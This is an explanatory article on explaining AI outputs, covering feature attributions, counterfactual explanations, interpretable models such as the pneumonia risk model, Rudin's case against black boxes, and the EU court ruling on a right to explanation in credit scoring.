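# Explaining Cause and Effect to Users of AI Systems: Why Input-Output Explanations Fail as Systems Grow More Complex

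## What it means to explain why an AI system gave an output

To explain an AI system's output is to say why the system gave that output for the input it received. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans and estimate risks, and the public asks chatbots all kinds of questions. People affected by the results often want a reason, and in some places the law entitles them to one. The research field of explainable AI, or XAI, develops methods for providing these reasons.

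Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the work of explaining AI outputs back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that ran on rules written by people and could explain its own conclusions. Most current systems instead run on a model, a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit a large set of examples. Even the people who build these systems struggle to explain their outputs. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, concede that researchers still have no basic understanding of why such models give the outputs they do.

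Most XAI methods produce input-output explanations, which explain a result in terms of the system's inputs without describing what happens inside. Most are also post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model is built. The alternative is an interpretable model, built so that a person can see directly how each input affects the result.

### Three questions, two of them about the model

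A refused loan applicant who asks "why?" may want to know which of their details made a difference, what they would have to change to get the loan, or whether those details really make a person less likely to repay. The first two questions are about how the bank's model works, and an analyst with access to it could answer them from the model alone. The third depends on how borrowers behave, so studying the model can't settle it. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and remark that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions separate.

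All three are causal questions, and the natural way to answer any of them is to intervene, that is, to change one thing on purpose, hold the rest fixed, and see what happens. An analyst can type a larger savings figure into the model and read the new score in a second. To find out whether savings make people repay, someone would have to give money to some borrowers but not to similar ones, then wait to see who repays.

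Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations of AI systems describe only the model unless someone has done extra work to connect them to the world. Suppose LIME, a popular post hoc method, marks age as important in a loan decision. The explanation would look the same whether age affects repayment, stands in for something else, or matters to the model because it picked up an old bias from the bank's records.

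Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrate the difference between explaining a model and explaining the data. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but left out body mass index (BMI). One standard method of assigning credit to measurements gave BMI none, since the model never uses it. Another method, which accounts for how the measurements correlate in the population, gave BMI some. They defend both methods. An applicant refused a loan needs an explanation that follows the bank's model, while a cancer biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares about the disease rather than one particular model of it. That seems right, though credit based on correlation only marks a gene as worth testing.

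Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, write the question about the world as a formula. The effect of an input X on an outcome Y is

E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)],

the average outcome if one set X to a high value, minus the average if one set it to a low value. (They rescale every input, so that +1 and −1 lie one standard deviation above and below the mean.) They then compare this effect with an input's usefulness for prediction in a handful of small causal patterns. The table applies their patterns to loans.

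| How the input relates to repayment | Example | Useful to the model? | Would changing it change repayment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes repayment directly | Income | Yes | Yes |
| It acts only through another input that the model has | A training course that raises income | Hardly | Yes |
| It shares a cause with repayment, and the model has that cause | Owning a dishwasher, which also depends on income | No | No |
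| Repayment affects it | Letters from a debt collector | Yes | No |
| Repayment and another input both affect it | A place on the bank's list of accounts to review | Yes | No |

The training course row should worry anyone who acts on explanations, because a list of the model's most important inputs would put the course near the bottom even though a borrower could actually take it. Flaxman and colleagues trained a system to estimate the effects in the last column from ordinary tables of data. In simulated worlds with simple linear relationships, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.74 when the data had hidden common causes, so even a method designed to answer questions about the world depends on which variables are missing from its data.

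### A score anyone can work out

Suppose a bank uses this rule, and lends to anyone who reaches 20:

score = 2 × years in job + 3 × savings in thousands − 5 × missed payments

An applicant with four years in her job, savings of 3,000 and one missed payment scores 8 + 9 − 5 = 12, which is eight points short. The bank can tell her exactly what would have made up the difference. Four more years in the job would have been enough, as would about 2,670 more in savings. Without the missed payment she would have scored 17, so she would also have needed another 1,000 in savings. Each of these is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of the form "had this input been different, the decision would have been different".

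To say which inputs made a difference, the bank also needs a baseline, a reference applicant to compare her with. Say the average applicant has six years in the job, savings of 4,000 and no missed payments, and so scores 24. Our applicant scores 12 points lower, of which 4 come from her shorter employment, 3 from her smaller savings and 5 from her missed payment. A method that gives each input a number in this way is called a feature attribution, where a "feature" is an input to the model. For an additive rule, the number is the input's weight times its distance from the average. SHAP, a widely used method, extends the idea to models without such a simple formula. The numbers depend on the baseline. Against a reference applicant with only two years in the job, her four years would count in her favour.

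The missed payment accounts for the largest share of the gap and savings for the smallest. Yet more savings alone would have got her the loan, while removing the missed payment would not have. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) makes the general point that changing the important inputs may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a different result. Applicants who get a ranked list of factors from a bank therefore cannot tell from it what to do.

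The rule "minus five for every missed payment" is a global explanation because it applies to all applicants. The explanation of this applicant's 12 points is local. When a score is additive, simple arithmetic is enough to get every local explanation from the global rule, but this is the first convenience lost as systems grow more complex.

### When the effect of a missed payment has no single value

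Suppose the bank now treats a missed payment as less serious when the customer has savings. The penalty for each missed payment becomes 8 minus the customer's savings in thousands, with a minimum of zero. Our applicant's penalty is still 5 and the score is still 12. But a customer with savings of 1,000 now loses 7 points for a missed payment, one with 6,000 loses 2, and one with 8,000 loses nothing.

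This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The penalty for a missed payment now depends on the customer's savings. The bank could report an average, but if half its customers hold 1,000 and half hold 7,000, the average penalty is 4 points and no customer receives that penalty. The effect of savings has changed too. Another thousand now adds 3 points to our applicant's score directly and reduces her penalty by 1 point, so 2,000 more would get her the loan, compared with about 2,670 under the old rule.

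Attributing the loss to particular inputs also gets harder. She would have kept those 5 points if she had not missed the payment, or if she had had savings of 8,000. Any division of the 5 points between the missed payment and her low savings therefore depends on a convention.

### What makes a system more complex

A person can still work out on paper how two inputs interact. With 20 inputs, 190 pairs might interact, and if larger groups can interact too, there are more than a million possible combinations. More inputs and more interactions are the most familiar sources of complexity, and both can occur in a rule that a person wrote down.

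Other sources of complexity change the nature of the problem. Developers may let a computer learn the rule from data, so no one states it. When the output is partly random, as it usually is with chatbots, an input only makes an answer more or less likely. A system may also work in many steps, each using the result of the one before, and an early chance result can affect every later step. Martens and colleagues note that AI systems often combine several models with business rules and blacklists, so even a perfect explanation of a bank's credit model may miss the rule that caused a customer's rejection.

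Learned rules are not secret, but a large model can contain too many numbers for anyone to read. A programmer who wants to know why the score came to 12 can open the code, find the line that subtracts the penalty and watch it run. Anyone with the file for a neural network, the most common kind of large learned model, can likewise print out its weights, the numbers that multiply and combine the inputs in layer after layer. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, for anyone to download. Reading them all at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years.

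Neural networks are hard to explain partly because of their size, but also because no one gives any single weight a job. The penalty line in the bank's code is there because someone wanted a penalty. Training, by contrast, repeatedly adjusts all the weights together in whatever direction reduces the error on the examples, and each weight's effect on the result depends on the others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between having a complete description of how a network learns, including the code and the data, and having practical understanding. Researchers can have the first without the second, which means being able to predict roughly what will happen without doing the full calculation, and to intervene successfully.

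Recent AI models can read through far more weights than a person would, and several groups have tested how much they learn from them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted one known relationship in most of them. In some, the risk of death rose only when two laboratory values were both high. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given the weights as text and no tools, found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found the interaction in only one of three runs, and its estimates of the strength ranged from zero to more than twice the true value, even though the prompt was identical each time. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the tool hid the weights and returned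 only predictions, so the benefit came from trying inputs and observing the results. This is encouraging for input-output explanation of small models, but each network held only one planted pattern, and real models may contain more.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image-recognition networks with about 125,000 weights each, but no tools. The model did accurate arithmetic on the outer layers but showed no sign of following the computation from input to output. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. Most of these results came from single runs, and only one model was tested.

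Analysis tools help a great deal in explaining a network's outputs. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own analysis programs on small networks. It passed all 448 tests in which the weights alone determined the right answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data. Most of those tests also depended on how the network would behave with real data that Astra did not have, so the failures cannot be attributed to learned weights alone. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks, which suggests that the limit is not fixed.

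### Who is asking, and whether the answer is true

Even a full trace of a network's arithmetic would be useless to most people who ask for an explanation. A developer looking for errors can use it, and will usually also want to know how the model behaves across many cases. A doctor needs to decide whether to rely on the result for one patient. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) suggests that her exchange with the system should resemble a discussion between two doctors. Because her job is to treat the patient, she is also likely to take an explanation of the model as an explanation of the patient's condition. A loan applicant mostly wants to know what to change to get approved. A regulator wants evidence that the system follows the rules for everyone, which an explanation of one applicant's result can't provide.

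Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation of a complex model cannot be both accurate and simple enough for users. The first loan score doesn't have this problem, since its explanation is both short and exact. The second has one interaction, so its explanation already needs an extra sentence.

A short explanation can be true even if it leaves things out, and whether it is true is separate from whether it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result, and plausible if people find it convincing. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that names "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Most applicants would believe this, and some might stay in a bad job because of it. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that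 is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge reads an explanation of a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending and wrongly believes it describes how the model made the prediction.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

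A more promising check is to remove the input that the explanation names and see whether the output changes. But a ranked list of inputs assumes that each contributes independently, which is false when they interact. In practice, many people don't know how to check explanations. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty in their work. A language model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before an answer) can be fluent without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that different tests of faithfulness can lead to different conclusions, and describes the problem as unsolved.

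Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong for some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is and for which cases. For example, "A missed payment lowers the score by five points" fairly describes the bank's second rule for customers with savings of around 3,000, but it is false for a customer with 8,000.

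## A pneumonia model whose every effect can be read

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided that these were too dangerous to use on patients. They had discovered the problem through a simpler program that learned if-then rules people can read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

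Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that it lowers the risk of death matched the patient records. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The records listed who had asthma and who died, but not the treatment in between. A hospital that acted on the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had been keeping them alive.

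The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same kind of data, but nobody could find it inside them. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining a network without the asthma patients, but they worried more about similar patterns they did not know of. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care, and a network would then recommend sending them home too. So the project used logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight, much like the bank's additive score. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

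This caution had a price. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

### One curve per input

Caruana and colleagues went back to another of the project's datasets to see whether a readable model could do better. It covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died, and described each with 46 inputs such as age, temperature and blood test results. They trained a generalized additive model, which replaces each weight of a logistic regression with a curve. They also allowed a few terms for pairs of inputs:

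ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for input j, and fᵢⱼ is a term for the interaction between inputs i and j. The training method fits the curves first, then looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which makes 56 terms in all. Each single-input term can be drawn as a curve, and each pair term as a coloured grid.

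On 4,352 patients held back for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the new model came close to the neural network's performance.

To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads off the number of points it adds to the risk score. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Suppose an 86-year-old's fever adds one point and every other term is zero. The score is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of about 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, it is −1.47, or about 19%.

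Without the fever, their risks would be about 14% and 8%. The fever adds one point to both patients' scores, but it raises the older one's risk by 16 percentage points and the younger one's by 11. So for a doctor who thinks in probabilities, an input's effect depends on the patient even when its effect on the score is fixed.

The curves also exposed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve showed high risk at very low and very high rates, but was uninformative between 40 and 120 because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, apparently because it was normal or had not been measured.

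Asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model too, but an expert can quickly fix that by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average score. The curves also showed two patterns that the 1990s researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

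### Why the asthma term is not a fact about asthma

The asthma term gives exactly the number of points that the model adds for asthma, but it is badly wrong as an explanation of pneumonia. The model estimates how likely patients are to die if hospitals treat them as they did when the data were collected. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know how likely that person is to die if sent home. In the notation of the previous section, the model estimates P(death | asthma), while the doctor needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)).

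Since asthma patients usually got intensive care, the records contain little information about how they would have fared without it. The right value for the term therefore has to come from medical knowledge. Deleting the term is safer than leaving it in, but it means assuming that asthma makes no difference, which is also false.

The risk also jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the earlier jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. The later jump might also be an accident of the sample. They also warn that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the other curves, because the inputs are correlated. Retraining without the asthma column could shift part of the pattern to wheezing, another of the 46 inputs, where it would be harder to recognize.

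Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a reliable model with a faithful explanation can only suggest a hypothesis about the world, which then needs support from other sources. People could make sense of the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthma patients, which they could not have learned by studying the model.

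### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Readable models let experts catch such errors, and Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that there is usually no good reason to use anything else for important decisions. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated for people to understand. She thinks post hoc explanations of black boxes make matters worse.

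Like Jacovi and Goldberg, she holds that any explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

An explanation can also predict a model's output well while getting its workings wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so it could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. (The scores could still be unfair to Black defendants, but that is a separate question.)

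Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy must suffer when a model is readable, at least for data with meaningful inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years in just three cases:

- the person is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates. The short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

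This striking comparison provides little evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition provides better evidence. The organizers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on the competition's data.

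She also has a theory of why this should happen often. Limited data is usually not enough to identify one best model, so many different models will be almost equally accurate. The larger and more varied this group, the more likely it is to include a readable model. She acknowledges that finding it may take a lot of computing and expertise, but thinks the effort is worthwhile when people's freedom or health is at stake.

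Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker version seems easier to defend, because hospitals and courts would learn how much accuracy they gain by giving up a readable model.

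Some of her critics accept much of this. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) agrees that readable models are preferable for simple, structured data, but notes that some of AI's most important contributions to medicine came from black boxes that process complex data such as scans. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand roughly how a system behaves, make better decisions and justify them. These benefits may be real, but better decisions do not show that the explanations are faithful.

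### How much accuracy a readable model costs

For tabular data, where each row is a case and each column an input, recent comparisons mostly support Rudin. Many of them test the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a newer kind of additive model with curves and pairwise terms. An EBM learns by repeatedly cycling through the inputs, each time adding a small correction to one input's curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes this process and lists benchmark results in which EBMs matched XGBoost, a leading black-box method, at predicting income and detecting card fraud. For heart disease, the EBM had an AUC of 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851.

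*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) is a broader test, covering 24 real-world datasets. EBMs had an average AUC of 0.9080, against 0.9094 for LightGBM, another leading black-box method. Two readable models that were more compact did somewhat worse than the leaders, so compactness does reduce performance. No readable method is always the right choice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the leaders at predicting quantities, but the best method for sorting cases into classes varied from dataset to dataset.

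A model can also be too big to read even when each of its parts is readable. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as the best black box they tried, but it had more than 4,000 terms, so they could show only the few that mattered most for each patient.

Additive models do fall behind when the result depends mainly on interactions among many inputs, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. On the other hand, complicated patterns may not hold up when a model moves to a new hospital. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out when a model would do better without them. Let g₁ be the nonlinear part of the pattern at the first hospital and g₂ the nonlinear part at the second. In their simplest case,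 a model that keeps g₁ has a squared error at the second hospital that differs from a purely linear model's by

‖g₁‖² − 2⟨g₁, g₂⟩

where ‖g₁‖² is the average of g₁ squared and ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is the average of the two multiplied together. If g₂ has the same shape as g₁ but only 40% of its size, the difference is 0.2 × ‖g₁‖². It is positive, so the linear model wins. At 60% the complicated model wins. Linearity is no protection against the asthma problem, though, because a yes-or-no input needs only a single weight. Logistic regression learned the misleading pattern as easily as the other models did.

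Rudin's position is harder to defend for images, because a single pixel means almost nothing and a curve for each pixel would be useless. She describes a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head and throat to those of known sparrows, then add up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. The explanation is part of the calculation, which is an advantage over a post hoc explanation. But a viewer sees only that the network treats two heads as similar, not why, because the similarity comes from layers that nobody can read.

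No readable model can currently replace a chatbot. The effect of a word depends on the words around it, so almost everything in language is an interaction, and the leading language models are all neural networks. Rudin's rule is therefore most useful where hospitals, banks and courts work with data in tables.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Readable models help only if people notice when something is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Its simplest version used two inputs:

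price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only the predicted price. Other participants were given a model with eight inputs, either visible or hidden, that was almost as accurate. Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly always the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

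In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its workings hidden. Following the model more closely could have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants.

The researchers then showed them a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula priced its 726 square feet at $1,516,000, which was far too high because the formula did not account for how unusual it is to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. People who could see how the formula worked corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, had the same result. In both experiments, people who saw all eight inputs and their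 weights were especially bad at predicting ordinary prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and this time seeing its formula did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes. In a fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who got the warning corrected the model's price more, and seeing the formula no longer made much difference.

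The participants were members of the public using one simple model, so doctors might behave differently. The visible formula did help the researchers, who designed the odd apartments after noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. Caruana and colleagues also found the asthma problem by examining the whole model, when no patient was waiting for a decision. A hospital could do the same by having experts check every curve in advance. Doctors at the bedside may need only the prediction and a warning when a patient is unusual.

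### The difficulty of explaining even a single tree

Some explanations are hard to produce even when the whole model is visible. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to reach a decision. Someone whose application is rejected might ask for the fewest inputs that would have to change to reverse that decision. A computer can find them quickly by going through every path that ends in acceptance, counting the test results on each that differ from the applicant's, and picking the path with the fewest differences.

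The applicant might instead ask for the smallest set of facts that guaranteed the rejection, whatever the other inputs were. Finding this set is much harder, because it has to rule out every path to acceptance, and one fact may block several paths. With 46 inputs there are about 70 trillion possible sets. Some methods can avoid checking them all in many cases, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. It is easy to find a set with no unnecessary facts by starting with all of them and dropping each one in turn if the rest still guarantee the rejection. The resulting explanation is true but may not be the shortest.

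*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) analyses these questions for trees, forests and lists of if-then rules. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) does the same for additive models without pairwise terms. The table combines these results with earlier ones for neural networks, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) summarizes. "Hard" means no known method is fast in every case.

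| Model | Fewest inputs to change | Fewest inputs that guarantee the result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model, each input with a short list of possible values | Easy | Easy |
| EBM with continuous inputs | Hard | Hard |
| Single decision tree | Easy | Hard |
| List of if-then rules | Hard | Hard |
| Forest of decision trees | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Harder still |

The result for rule lists is surprising, because they look simpler than trees. The difficulty appears only as lists grow, so it doesn't affect Rudin's list of three rules. The result for EBMs may also matter less than it seems. An EBM makes its predictions from lookup tables, so a computer can usually run through each input's possible effects, which makes the problem easy in the first row.

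The problem is more serious for forests. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that as the number of trees grows, it becomes hard even to check whether a given set of inputs guarantees the result. A bank could then struggle to confirm that the reason it gave an applicant was true, let alone that it was the shortest possible. But these are worst cases. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) describes a method that converts a forest into a form from which a computer can efficiently list all the sufficient reasons for a decision and all the shortest ways to reverse it. The conversion takes a lot of computation, but it worked on forests trained on a wide range of datasets.

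## A credit score in Vienna and the legal right to an explanation

In the European Union, people refused by an automated system can demand an explanation, so a bank that cannot tell whether its own reasons are true has a legal problem. The EU's highest court set out what people can demand in a case about a phone contract that cost 10 euros a month.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025),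 the agency had sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city declined, saying the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. She sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna noticed that the score the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, even though she had been refused because profiling classed her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. If the court was right, the agency had explained a score that had nothing to do with her refusal.

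### What "equal weighting" leaves out

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data about CK behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

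The expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

An invented example shows why the agency's phrase explained so little. Suppose an agency gives people between 0 and 100 points each for their age group, address and sex, takes the plain average, and approves anyone with at least 50. One woman gets 60 for her age group, 20 for her address and 55 for her sex. Her average is 45, so she fails. Another woman gets 90, 80 and 85, so she passes with an average of 85. The agency weighted the data equally for both women, so equal weighting can't explain why only one passed.

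The agency had told CK about the weights but not the values, which are the third item on the expert's list. The intervals matter too, because the first woman could not work out from the formula alone when she would pass. If everyone from 25 to 34 gets 60 points for age and everyone from 35 to 44 gets 75, she would pass on her 35th birthday, when her average rises to exactly 50.

### What the court decided

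In 2022, the Vienna court sent the CJEU its questions about two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, and can give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

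Neither article uses the words "right to an explanation". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which left it unclear whether people had a right to one. The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", which varies between the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word closer to "useful", the Romanian one uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones put more stress on importance. The court decided that these meanings complement each other, and that people must also be able to understand the information.

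The law's purpose mattered more. People can't properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so in its judgment of 27 February 2025 the court found that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data.

The word "actually" matters for CK, who can demand the profile that the agency passed to the phone company. If that profile differs from the good score the agency sent her, the agency must also explain the difference. Even a clear account of some other calculation does not satisfy the law, so faithfulness is close to being a legal requirement.

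The court also ruled that a company can't comply by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. Either explanation would be faithful to the system but not concise and intelligible enough. The customer has to be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain.

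The Vienna court thought that only the expert's full list would allow anyone to check the agency's account. The CJEU neither adopted nor rejected the list, but the formula on it would not count as an explanation if it was complex. Most people can follow a plain average of three numbers, so an agency with a score that simple might still comply by sending the formula along with the customer's values.

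The court did suggest that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. In the invented example, the agency might write, "You would have passed if your address had scored 35 points instead of 20." This is a counterfactual explanation, and it is much shorter than a description of the whole procedure.

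### When an explanation can be both true and short

The court assumes that a company can always find an explanation that is both true and short. Afroogh and colleagues think that an explanation of a complex model cannot be both accurate and simple. Who is right depends on the model and on what the explanation is about.

An explanation of a three-factor average can be both concise and accurate. An additive model with dozens of terms is harder to explain, because a letter that lists them all is no longer concise. But a few terms often account for most of one customer's score, so the company can give the exact size of those few and truthfully add that the rest made little difference. Additive models do nearly as well as black boxes on most tabular data, so a credit agency that used one could meet its legal duty while losing little accuracy.

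The conflict is real for a large forest of decision trees or a neural network, where so many inputs interact that any short rule about addresses will be false for some customers. A company that uses such a model can't briefly state the principles it applied to everyone.

It can still make short, true statements about one customer. Anyone with access to the model can check the sentence about the 35 points by changing that one input and rerunning the model, however complex it is. A claim that the address guaranteed the refusal would be much harder to confirm.

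Such statements are weak because many of them are true at once and the company chooses which to send. In the invented example, the woman would also have passed if her sex had scored 70 points instead of 55. An agency that preferred not to draw attention to this could write only about her address. Its letter would be true, but she would never learn of the factor most likely to support a discrimination complaint. The court's demand that people understand which of their data the company used offers some protection, since the agency would have to disclose that it used her sex.

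A company that has to explain a complex model's decision briefly and accurately may be able to give only a list of the data used and a few checked statements about what would have changed the result. It is doubtful that this explains the "principles" of the decision. The court's suggestion implies that it could be enough, but the court left the Vienna court to decide.

Even a full explanation of the score would not tell CK whether people at her address are really less likely to pay their bills.

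### Who gets to see the secret

Austrian law supported the agency's argument about trade secrets, because people generally had no right to see information if that would endanger a company's business secrets. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule, because a data protection authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores probably would.

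*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, calls this a first step, since credit agencies have long refused to reveal how they weight people's data and consumers still can't get that information directly. This limit applies to anything a company successfully claims as secret, but the explanation itself should go straight to the customer.

Showing the secret to a judge also makes it possible to check the explanation CK receives. She needs something short that she can understand, while a court's expert needs the formula and the values to find out whether the short version is true, so they can be given separate documents. The Vienna court had worried that a company could send out false explanations if nobody could check them.

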